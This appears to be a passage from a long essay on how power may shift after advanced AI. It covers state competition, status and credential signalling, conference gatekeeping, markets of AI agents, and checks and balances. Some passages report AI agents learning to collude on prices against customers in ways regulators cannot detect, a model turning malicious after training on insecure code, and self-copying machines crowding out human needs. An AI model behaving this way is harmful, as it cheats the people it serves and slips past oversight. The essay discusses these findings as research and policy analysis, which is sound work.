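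*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes Patell's reply as a direct rebuttal. In that reply, citizens can keep their welfare if only two states compete. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population.

The number of states could determine whether a state can treat its citizens well and survive. In a simple example, a state has a military strength of 80 if it treats its citizens well and 100 if it exploits them. Defence is easier than attack, so an attacker needs more than 1.5 times the defender's strength. Against one rival with a strength of 100, the state can treat its citizens well and still be safe, because the rival would need more than 120. But if a smaller state with a strength of 40 joins the rival, together they have 140 and can conquer the state. If it had exploited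 its citizens, they would have needed more than 150, and it would have survived.

A third state can also make the defender safer. If the smaller state sided with the defender, the two would have a combined strength of 120, and the rival would need more than 180 to defeat them. A state's safety depends on how large a coalition it might face, how much easier defence is than attack, and how much strength it gives up by treating its people well. Having only two states helps because no coalition can form, but it is not enough on its own. If AI raised the strength of an exploitative rival from 100 to 130 and added nothing to a state that treats its citizens well, the rival could conquer that state without any allies. MacInnes and colleagues describe this danger.

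States might also refrain from exploiting their citizens for military advantage as long as all their rivals refrain too. If every state has a 5% chance each year of getting a government that breaks this understanding, a state with one rival can expect it to last 20 years. With nine rivals, the chance that at least one breaks it is 37% each year, and the understanding lasts less than three years on average.

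Military pressure has not always hurt citizens. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (2016) finds that after 1945, democracies with strong allies responded to such pressure by first cutting taxes and shifting spending towards social programmes. They raised taxes later, as part of a new bargain with their citizens. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes at once and took as much wealth as they could. The democracies' response makes sense if a government needs its citizens' cooperation to compete. AI agents that fight, build and administer would reduce that need. Suppose spending 20 on health and education used to add 30 to a state's strength, a net gain of 10. If it now adds only 5, every competing state is under pressure to cut that spending.

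Growth could relieve some of this pressure. A state that spends 20 of its 100 units of output on its citizens gives up a fifth of what it could spend on competing with other states. If AI raises output to 1,000 units and citizens' needs stay the same, it gives up only 2%, too little to decide most wars. Even if the state no longer needed its citizens, they might then live as well as before, or better, on a much smaller share of output.

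In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe says that people who want to shape history should put their effort where it can have a lasting effect. In the three-state example, asking one state to weaken itself for its citizens' sake would achieve little, because the others might conquer it. Better defences would achieve more. If an attacker needed twice the defender's strength, the state that treats its citizens well would be safe from both the coalition with a strength of 140 and the AI-equipped rival with a strength of 130.

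## Status of professions, credentials and gatekeeping institutions

Economic growth could let a state treat its citizens well even after it stopped needing them, but growth cannot raise everyone's status, because one group can move up only if another moves down.

A person can also lose status while earning as much as before. Suppose people admire a solicitor's elegant letters, partly because few others could write them, and take them as evidence of a good education and a sharp mind. Once an AI agent writes equally good letters for anyone who asks, hers are no longer evidence of either. Her fees may not change, because the law still reserves some work for people with a licence, but the licence can't preserve people's admiration. The loss of status may take years to show, since status, as Magee and Galinsky argued, tends to perpetuate itself.

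### Who Cowen expects to rise and fall

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a January 2024 Bloomberg column that AI would "radically disrupt power relations in society". In an excerpt posted on Marginal Revolution as *What are the actual dangers of advanced AI?*, he predicted that people who work with words and symbols would lose income, influence and esteem. He expected writing well to become less valuable within five years, because AI can improve almost any text, and knowing several languages to become less useful too. Even if AI could not write better books than people, readers might prefer to spend their time talking to it. Western societies have given high status to people with ideas for centuries, and Cowen thought AI might reverse that.

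By May 2026, Tyler Cowen was making more specific predictions. In a talk described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, he said AI would change most jobs but not cause mass unemployment. Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners, who had spent decades mastering elite credentials, might lose out. People who take the initiative and work out how to use agents would gain, including immigrants and workers in developing countries who never had access to those credentials. He also expected charisma and looks to matter more.

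Cowen added that losing status hurts people more than gaining it pleases them. If so, reshuffling a status ranking does net harm. For example, if moving down one place hurts twice as much as moving up one place pleases, two people who swap places are worse off overall. A country could therefore become angrier even if everyone's income rose.

Credentials may keep their worth longer in government, higher education, health care and non-profits, which often hire by them. Cowen puts these sectors at 40% to 50% of the American economy and expects them to adjust very slowly. His forecast that the elite will lose conflicts with Ide and Talamàs's model of the firm, in which the most knowledgeable people gain as long as AI knows less than they do. Cowen's elite would lose only if AI caught up with its knowledge, or if its rank had depended more on credentials than on knowledge.

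### Displaced elites as organisers

Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, expects educated people who fall in rank to fight back. He contrasts American men without degrees with horses, whose US population fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as cars and tractors spread. Unlike the horses, the men could vote, and many workers chose populists such as Donald Trump. But Turchin thinks discontented masses need organisers to make a revolution, and that these come from "counter-elites", groups that have broken away from the elite or failed to get into it. He considers a surplus of highly educated young people the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011.

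Turchin worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, and the United States had 4 lawyers per 1,000 people in 2010, up from 1.5 in 1970. About a quarter of law graduates' reported starting salaries are near $190,000 and about half are near $60,000, with almost none in between. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

A modest cut in the number of good posts can greatly increase the number of disappointed candidates. If 12,000 graduates compete for 10,000 good posts, 2,000 miss out. If AI removes a fifth of the posts, that number doubles to 4,000. Even a few thousand could matter if they become organisers, because each worker in the revolt model has to guess alone whether the regime is weak enough to fall, and a trusted organiser can reduce that uncertainty.

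The historical evidence is weaker than the list of famous lawyers suggests. Turchin's list includes Abraham Lincoln, who put down a rebellion rather than leading one. Turchin himself also notes that a law degree is the surest route to American political office for anyone who isn't very rich, so lawyers may lead revolutions only because they lead most kinds of politics.

Peter Mott, one of Turchin's readers, also argued that the United States has too few angry young people for serious unrest, and no story of a better future to unite them. Turchin agreed that the most dangerous age group had been shrinking since the late 2010s, but said age was not the most important cause. On the second point, Mott quoted Jack Goldstone, a scholar of revolutions whose work Turchin cites. Goldstone later wrote that he had understated the role of ideology, and that people in distress rarely unite without a shared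 account of who has wronged them. AI may not easily provide such an account, since Americans in Baccini's survey were less drawn to authoritarian leaders when machines took jobs than when companies moved them abroad. Another reader complained that the salary figures were old. Turchin replied that newer data still show two groups, although the well-paid one is shrinking.

### When everyone can afford the signal

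The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a credential can have value even if earning it teaches nothing. Employers cannot observe ability directly, but they can observe whether someone has done something that less able people find harder, such as finishing a degree. Suppose being thought able is worth 10 to an applicant, and the time and effort of preparing a polished application amount to 4 for an able person and 12 for anyone else. An able person gains 6 by sending one and anyone else would lose 2, so only able people send one and the employer can trust it as a sign of ability.

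AI then cuts the cost of a polished application to 1 for both groups. Everyone sends one, so it no longer carries any information about the sender. If half the applicants are able, and being thought to have an even chance of being able is worth 5, each applicant ends up with 5 − 1 = 4.

| Test | Cost to the able | Cost to others | Who takes it | The able end up with | Others end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
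| Polished application before AI | 4 | 12 | Only the able | 6 | 0 |
| Polished application with AI | 1 | 1 | Everyone | 4 | 4 |
| Questions about their work in person | 3 | 11 | Only the able | 7 | 0 |

Able applicants lose 2 and the others gain 4, so applicants as a group are better off, mainly because the able ones no longer spend so much effort proving themselves. But employers can't tell whom to choose, and some jobs go to people who do them badly.

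A signal separates the two groups only if it costs the able less than 10 and the others more than 10. A fall in the signal's cost is therefore harmless as long as it still costs the others more than 10. An employer whose old test has failed can look for one that AI does not make easy, as in the last row.

### Evidence from job applications

On Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website, an employer may get about 60 applications within minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models were widespread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted that the worker would finish the job.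 After language models spread, it no longer did, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative proposals and found that losing this signal entirely changed who was hired far more than it changed the total gain to workers and employers. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the total gain fell by 1%.

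Employers can also turn to other signals. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on the same website before and after April 2023, when the site gave some members a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. The correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the applicant fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. The correlation between that decision and the applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. This shift favours established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute for tailored letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

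Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. This is consistent with the simulation, because the link between tailoring and callbacks had weakened by only about half, and the data end five months after the tool's launch.

Recruiters who look closely may still tell applicants apart. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements came in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued excellent human-written letters more. This helps good writers only when recruiters can recognise such letters, but employers on Freelancer.com could not see who had used the AI tool.

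### A conference with twice as many papers

Journals, universities, courts and public agencies also sort submissions, and all have relied on good ones being hard to produce. The software expert Daniel Lemire (2026) writes in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics within a few weeks. The proofs in such a thesis are as useful as ever to readers who want the results, but the thesis is no longer good evidence that its author is an able mathematician.

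Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently, faced this problem early. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which STOC is one of the two most prestigious. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers worry about authors who use AI to solve important problems and then cannot explain the solution or why anyone wanted it. The previous two editions each received about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for the 2027 edition, or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

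STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. The *Author Video Instructions* require the speaker to be visible, and the conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

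Submissions doubled despite the cap. It restrains only the most prolific authors, so it does little if the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers. ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, allows most authors 20 papers but limits those who have never published at a major AI conference to one.

The video is meant to be a task that is still hard for people who don't understand their own paper. The Computational Complexity blog post *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) argues that faking the whole video with AI would be too expensive for now, and that reviewers would probably notice an AI-written script. A determined author could still rehearse such a script, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question.

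A group of theory faculty quoted in Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) asks hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also wants departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works by asking live questions, for example in a blackboard talk. If only three recent papers count, a fourth doesn't help the candidate, so candidates have less reason to produce papers in bulk. According to Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, many European employers and funders already judge candidates on a few papers that the candidates choose, though the practice is far from universal.

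The cut-off date favors people who started earlier. A researcher who wrote 20 papers before July 2026 can present them all, while a student who starts now can present three.

### Do gatekeepers lose authority or gain it?

More ordinary submissions make a gatekeeper's approval less informative, even if its reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose a conference receives 200 excellent papers and 600 ordinary ones, and its reviewers accept every excellent paper and mistakenly accept 5% of the ordinary ones. Of the 230 papers they accept, 87% are excellent. If the number of ordinary papers rises to 1,400, that share drops to 74%. If the reviewers also hurry and wrongly accept 10% of the ordinary papers, it drops to 59%. A new test that reduced the error rate to 2% would raise it to 88%. A gatekeeper with such a test might then gain authority, because its approval would show something about an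 author that the paper alone no longer does.

New tests can also give gatekeepers more discretion. An author can defend a proof against a hostile reviewer by showing that it is correct, but cannot defend a talk that way if the reviewer thought it was poor. Mathematicians also have more to decide when AI can prove results as hard as the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that choosing which questions matter and what counts as good research is now a central part of their job, and that they should be comfortable with changing the standard as AI improves. Mathematicians can rank one another this way, but they cannot make outsiders share their opinion of the profession.

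Braverman separates the complaint that mathematicians waste society's money from the complaint about their prestige. The complaint about money is weak because only about 8,000 people do academic research in mathematics in the United States. Mathematicians could therefore keep their salaries and still lose much of other people's awe.

So far, the new rules mostly favour people who are already established. STOC stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers, so a famous name can again influence a decision. ICLR's limit on newcomers and the cut-off date in the hiring proposal also favour established people, much as employers on Freelancer.com did when they turned to reputation. Computational Complexity also warns that judging papers by their videos could hurt people whose first language isn't English. This fits Cowen's prediction that personal presence will count for more. But it is a problem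 for his prediction that immigrants and other outsiders will rise, because they may produce better work with AI and still fail the tests that institutions adopt in response to it.

Courts and public agencies are in a weaker position than conferences because they can't easily limit what people send them. A conference can refuse an author's sixth paper, but a court generally has to deal with any claim that meets its rules, and American agencies have to consider public comments on proposed regulations. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make fake comments harder to recognise because each can be different. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 1,500, its backlog grows by 500 a year. Its judges could use AI to read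 the filings, but they wouldn't have time to check its work, so some of their real authority would pass to the AI system and its supplier.

Conferences may lose authority to other gatekeepers. The organisers of FOCS, the other leading theory conference, are asking researchers whether selecting the best work should remain one of its priorities (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026), in *FOCS community survey*). University departments have long relied on conferences for much of their sorting of candidates, and Fortnow repeats a saying that deans can't read but they can count. A department that reads three of a candidate's papers closely and questions the candidate at a blackboard depends less on conference decisions. Departments with no expert in the candidate's field cannot do this and would still have to rely on conferences or recommendation letters. Fortnow writes that many of these letters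 now seem to be AI-generated too.

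## Order among AI agents without a central designer

A spontaneous order is a regular pattern that arises from many people's actions without a designer. For example, the price of tin and the meaning of a word change in a fairly orderly way as people adjust to one another, though nobody is in charge of either. Several economists and AI researchers expect AI agents to form a spontaneous order too. Power might then stay dispersed, because each agent would be a small part of a system that no one runs.

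### Prices and the calculation debate

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the facts an economy depends on are never all in one place. A shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just come free. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics leave out the details that make it useful. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, whether or not they know why.

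Suppose five workshops each use one tonne of tin, which is worth 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 to them respectively. If supply falls from five tonnes to three, the price settles between 20 and 30. The two workshops that value tin least stop buying it, and the other three get a total value of 120 from the remaining tin. An official who didn't know these figures might cut each workshop's supply by 40%, which would yield a total of only 90 if value falls in proportion.

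Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without real markets in machines and materials, planners could not tell whether steel was worth more in railways or in hospitals. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. Abba Lerner refined the proposal, but no country ever ran its economy this way. Under the proposal, state managers would expand production until making one more unit cost as much as the unit sold for. If the board priced tin at 15 and four workshops each wanted one of the three available tonnes, the board would raise the price until one workshop dropped out.

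Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that he thought computers had made the task much simpler, because they could solve the equations in less than a second without the swings of a real market. He called the market a "computing device of the preelectronic age", though he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. But faster computation does not solve the knowledge problem Hayek raised, because somebody still has to supply the numbers in the equations. A workshop owner may not discover that she can manage without tin until its price rises and she tries to do without it.

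### Could AI replace prices?

Peter Boettke and Marian Tupy applied this argument to AI in a July 2025 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Human Progress, that responded to three recent proposals for AI to guide the economy. They argue that an AI planner cannot collect prices the way it would collect temperatures, because prices form only when people bid for scarce things. In their view, bidders who stand to lose money think carefully about what something is worth to them, and a simulated market cannot reproduce that. They add that AI learns from the past and cannot discover what nobody has imagined.

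Their point about stakes is more convincing than their point about imagination. AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, so they can do more than repeat the past. But an AI's estimate of what a baker would pay for an oven is still a guess until the baker pays. The argument also applies less to one of the three proposals, by the law professor Ted Parson, which would keep markets and have an AI adjust prices with taxes and subsidies to cover harms such as pollution. People would still buy and sell, so prices would still form.

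Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as arguing for decentralisation in general, not only for free markets. On that reading, a company whose AI ran a whole industry would face the same problem as a central planner. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument, quoted in DBx (2026), that productive knowledge is too "tacit, local, fleeting" for a centralised intelligence to gather. The strength of this argument depends on how much of that knowledge AI can record, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example of café managers.

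The economist Alex Tabarrok adds in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* that agents will themselves be buyers and sellers. Each AI system will have to anticipate what the others do, so more computing power makes planners more capable but also makes the economy harder to plan. If every agent chooses between two actions, 20 agents can produce about a million combinations, and each further agent doubles the number. Tabarrok assumes that no AI system gets far ahead of the rest, while Cotra assumes the opposite in her argument about a company with a large lead.

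### Planned and unplanned agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies markets among agents by whether somebody designed them or they grew on their own, and by how permeable they are. A market is more permeable when events inside it more easily affect the human economy, and vice versa. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Closed to the human economy | Open to the human economy |
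|---|---|---|
| Designed | A laboratory lets agents trade with play money | An exchange lets agents trade for real money under fixed rules |
| Unplanned | Agents swap credits that buy only computing time | Agents buy and sell on ordinary websites |

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think the world is heading for an unplanned, open economy of AI agents. Each firm gains by connecting its agents to real customers, so no single firm can keep the economy closed. The danger is that a crash among agents would spread to people's savings and jobs before anyone could react. American share prices collapsed within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010, which researchers attribute partly to automated trading.

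A designed market could also offset differences in wealth. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing time. The result is fair, by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test, if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben get 100 credits each. Ana pays 70 for a fast computing slot that is worth 40 to Ben, and Ben pays 60 for a dataset that is worth 30 to Ana. If each purchase is worth its price to the buyer, each person has a total of 100 in value and leftover credits but would get only 70 from the other's bundle, so the result passes. But equal credits don't make the agents equally good at bidding, and people without agents would be left out.

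### General intelligence as a market

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a market of agents could become more capable than any of its members, which they call "patchwork AGI". To write a financial report, for example, one agent might hire a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. Using the most powerful model for every step would cost too much, so businesses have reason to combine cheaper specialists. With enough specialists, the network might be able to do anything a person can do, even if no single agent could. People might not notice when it reached that point, because developers test models one at a time.

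Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose rules for the market as well as safety tests for each agent. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged. Agents would pay a tax for burdening others, such as a fee for filling a shared database with near-duplicates. An agent would also deposit a bond before taking on an important task, and would lose it if an independent overseer found that it had misbehaved. If an agent could gain 50 by cheating and overseers caught one cheat in five, the bond would have to exceed 250 to make cheating unprofitable.

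Careful agents in such a market spend time and computing power on safety checks, so they may lose business to careless ones unless customers can tell them apart and will pay more for safety. Safety certificates could help, but Tomašev and colleagues admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

A market like this is only partly spontaneous, since somebody writes its rules and decides when to stop trading. That can be consistent with Hayek, because Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* describes general rules of property and contract as a framework in which an unplanned order can form. But while a rule against theft applies to everyone alike, another of the proposed rules would restrict any group of agents whose capabilities had grown too fast. Whoever chooses that threshold would have power over every large firm in the market.

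### Bargaining between neighbours

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes letting personal AI agents settle many conflicts that are now settled by law. The proposal builds on Ronald Coase's argument that people could resolve such conflicts privately if bargaining cost nothing. For instance, a delivery lorry's agent might pay residents a small fee so the lorry can use their street, where a child has asthma, or choose another route if that were cheaper.

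Suppose Dana likes to play the drums at weekends, and Omar lives next door with a baby who naps on Sundays. If they split any gains equally, their agents would reach these deals:

| Day | Worth of drumming to Dana | Worth of quiet to Omar | If Dana has a right to make noise | If Omar has a right to quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 30 | 50 | Omar pays Dana 40 to stop | No payment, and Dana doesn't play |
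| Saturday | 30 | 10 | No payment, and Dana plays | Dana pays Omar 20 to play |

Dana plays on Saturday and not on Sunday, whoever has the right. A law that banned drumming all weekend, or allowed it all weekend, would be wrong for one of the days. Without agents, though, the neighbours might never reach the Sunday deal. Their total gain from it is 20, so they won't bother if the time and embarrassment of discussing it outweigh that.

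The initial right still determines who pays. On Sunday, Omar is 40 better off if the law gives him a right to quiet. Wealth matters too, because if he could spare only 20, he couldn't buy the quiet. Krier accepts both points. He would start from existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them, and he suggests public funding so that everyone has an agent. A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute blog objected that people with more powerful agents could still cheat the others. Anthropic's trading experiment somewhat supports that worry, since people with weaker agents got worse prices and didn't seem to notice.

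Disputes with many parties are harder to settle, even if communication is effortless. Suppose three homeowners would accept a new building in return for payments of at least 20, 30 and 40, and the developer would pay up to 150 in total. Krier proposes that owners enter their minimums privately and that software turn them into one offer at a common price. The third owner could gain by exaggerating her minimum, although Krier says owners would gain nothing by doing so. The common price has to meet the highest minimum, which is hers. If she claims 49, the total is 147 and everyone gets 49, but if she claims 51, the total rises to 153 and a worthwhile deal collapses.

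Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. Even with one buyer and one seller, no voluntary bargaining rule can guarantee every worthwhile deal if each side's valuation is private and nobody subsidises the trade. Easier communication doesn't help, because people still have reason to hide their valuations. Krier's remedy is to tax owners on the price they claim. At 1% a year, an owner who priced a $1 million house at $10 million to block a project would owe $100,000 a year instead of $10,000. The tax discourages exaggeration, but it also penalises people who sincerely value their homes above the market price.

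Krier would still have the state enforce agreements and forbid risks that nobody should be able to buy, such as engineered pandemics.

### Identity, liability and records

People can make deals with each other because they know who the other party is and could take them to court. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the legal system does not yet make this possible with AI agents. If an agent told to make $1 million orders 5,000 lamps and never pays, the factory may be unable to find out who deployed the agent. Even if it can, the law seldom holds people responsible for acts they could not foresee or control.

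One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Another is to make the agent a legal person, as companies are, so that the factory could sue it directly. But if the agent had $10,000 and owed the factory $100,000, the factory would lose $90,000, while the person who profited from the agent might lose very little. Legal personhood would protect trading partners only if agents had to hold enough assets or insurance to cover their debts.

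Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that agents will need public registration under either arrangement. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, so cancelling the registration would work as an off-switch. This would spread enforcement across the market, but whoever ran the registry could put any agent out of business.

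The state need not provide all of this. Hadfield and Koh note that merchants kept records of one another's conduct and formed exclusive clubs long before modern regulation, which helped trade flourish. Agents could do the same. A permanent record deters cheating, but it may also shut out an agent for one accident and steer all the business to a few agents with long histories. Hadfield adds that private registries bind only their members, so they do little for an outsider whom an agent harms.

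Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had no identity checks and no way of settling disputes. Jang reports in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* that more than a million agents registered within days, and that they drafted a constitution and invented a parody religion. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the network's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The result of a vote among them would have depended mainly on who had registered the most agents.

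### When agents make the same mistake

Most of Moltbook's agents were also copies of one model, Claude, according to Jang. This matters for markets because prices stay informative only if buyers' mistakes cancel out. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each misjudge what a coffee machine is worth to their owners by about $10. If the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, their average estimate is off by only about 10 cents. If they all run on one model that overvalues coffee machines by $10, their average estimate is off by the full $10, and manufacturers make too many.

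Using several companies' models would help less than it might seem. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Hadfield and Koh also doubt that agents pursue their owners' interests as consistently as economic theory assumes. The best model in one 2024 test of strategic reasoning scored only 33% better than guessing. Newer models are much more capable, but that does not show which goals they pursue. Researchers who trained one model to write insecure computer code found that it also began recommending hiring a killer to solve marital trouble. An economist who models an agent as a rational consumer could miss that kind of behaviour.

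### Experiments on norms and cooperation

Language-model agents can develop shared conventions without being told to. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in 2025 with groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list and earned points if their choices matched. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group, but the groups still settled on a single name. They also developed a collective preference for certain names even when individual agents had none, and in some cases a small, committed minority could make the whole group switch.

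Agreeing on a name is easy because everyone gains and nobody gives anything up. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues set a harder task, with five agents sharing a lake. Each month the agents chose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. Each agent could therefore take 10 tonnes a month from a full lake indefinitely. Across this and two similar tasks, even the best of 15 models avoided collapse in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, and when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

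Cooperation varies between models. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, agents could give away some of what they had, and the recipient got twice the amount. The most successful half of each group survived into the next generation, where new agents could learn from their strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous, while groups of GPT-4o did not. Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but never again after its partner defected once. It also failed to take turns with a partner who wanted to coordinate but preferred a different option.

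All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are probably out of date. The differences between models still challenge the idea of spontaneous order, because they suggest that companies' training choices partly determine which order emerges. If most agents came from one supplier, that supplier would strongly influence the norms of the whole market, even if it never told the agents what to do.

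### Learning to collude

Agents can also cooperate against their customers. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they learned to keep prices high and punish price cuts. They typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. With four sellers the figure fell to 56%, so more competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it.

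Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer got a similar result with language models in 2024. Two agents based on GPT-4, instructed to seek long-run profit, set prices for 300 rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, and apparently harmless changes in the instructions' wording affected how far above. The agents mentioned avoiding a price war in their written plans.

Some economists attribute these high prices to a failure of learning. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, whose work Hadfield and Koh discuss, argue that programs may stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting a rival is profitable. Making them explore more brings prices closer to the competitive level. Critics also doubt that real markets stay stable long enough for programs that need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. This objection is weaker for language models, which needed only 300 rounds.

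Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software after 2017. In the 2020 version of the study, where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did.

Customers' agents could push prices down again by comparing every offer, but sellers' agents can see the same offers. If undercutting a rival brings in an extra $100 a day and the rival takes a week to respond, the price cut earns $700. If the rival's agent responds within a minute, it earns about 7 cents. Fast, well-informed agents may therefore weaken the temptation that usually breaks up cartels, without exchanging any secret messages that a regulator could find.

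### Could agents leave people out?

A market among AI agents might run smoothly and still do people little good. In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that Hadfield and Koh describe, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers cannot always tell them from useful machines. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until machines produce only machines and human consumption falls to zero. Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 is a mutant, mutants double every year, and the others only replace themselves. Mutants would then be the majority after ten years.

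Inspection and registration could prevent this by helping buyers recognise mutants. But people could lose out even when every machine works as intended, because markets respond to what buyers can pay. If wages fell so far that people controlled only 5% of spending, they would get about 5% of output, and prices would still carry accurate information. Wider ownership of capital, which Growiec and colleagues favour, would address that problem more directly than better market rules.

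The researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition among AI systems. In a talk at the second post-AGI workshop, which Jang summarises, Millidge noted that ruthless competition in nature has produced great variety, because when one strategy becomes too common, others gain by specialising against it. Animals that cooperate often outcompete loners, and Millidge thinks the same pressure could lead AI systems to develop reciprocity and other traits that people value. The argument makes it more plausible that agents would cooperate with one another, but not necessarily with people, since humans are among the most cooperative animals and have still driven many other species to extinction.

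## Checks and balances among AI systems and the bodies that run them

Checks and balances keep power dispersed more deliberately than spontaneous order does, because someone designs an arrangement in which several bodies can each block or correct the others.

### Madison's argument

James Madison made the best-known case for checks and balances in *Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. He wanted each branch of government to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, and did not rely on officials' virtue or on written limits alone. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who enjoys the Senate's powers will defend them against a president, even if he cares little about liberty.

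Suppose a president tries to take over one of the legislature's powers. Legislators would lose 6 units if he succeeded and 2 by resisting, so they do better to resist if they have more than a one in three chance of stopping him. Madison's argument therefore holds only if the two sides have separate interests. If the president's own party controls the legislature, its members might lose only 1 unit if he succeeded, and resisting would never be worthwhile. The two sides also need comparable strength, because legislators with only a 10% chance of success would give in. Finally, legislators need a means to block him, such as refusing him money.

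Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch of a republic, so he favoured splitting it into two chambers and strengthening the executive. He regarded elections as the main control on government, and rivalry between the branches as an extra precaution. If citizens lose influence over their rulers as AI takes over their work, control of government will depend much more on that rivalry.

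### Four actors and five kinds of power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies Madison's reasoning to a society in which AI is a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises. It defines an actor as something that others have to plan around, whose outputs they treat as decisions and which they cannot easily bypass. A fraud-detection system is an actor if a bank freezes accounts whenever the system flags them, but a market is not, because its results come from many people's separate choices. The paper does not claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person.

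Any of the four actors can hold five kinds of power. Economic power is control over money, work and other resources. Epistemic power is control over what counts as fact, and narrative power is influence over how people interpret the facts. Authoritative power depends on others accepting a right to command, and physical power depends on force. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI currently has the most influence over epistemic and narrative power, and that this leads to other kinds of power. For example, an army chooses its targets from data, so influence over the data can affect where it uses force.

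They also list ways in which each actor can restrain or influence the others, including these:

| Who acts | On people | On the state | On enterprises | On AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Vote, protest | Strike, sue, buy elsewhere | Refuse to use it |
| State | Police, watch | – | Regulate, tax | Ban it, switch it off |
| Enterprises | Set prices, design products | Lobby, own key infrastructure | – | Choose its training data, limit its abilities |
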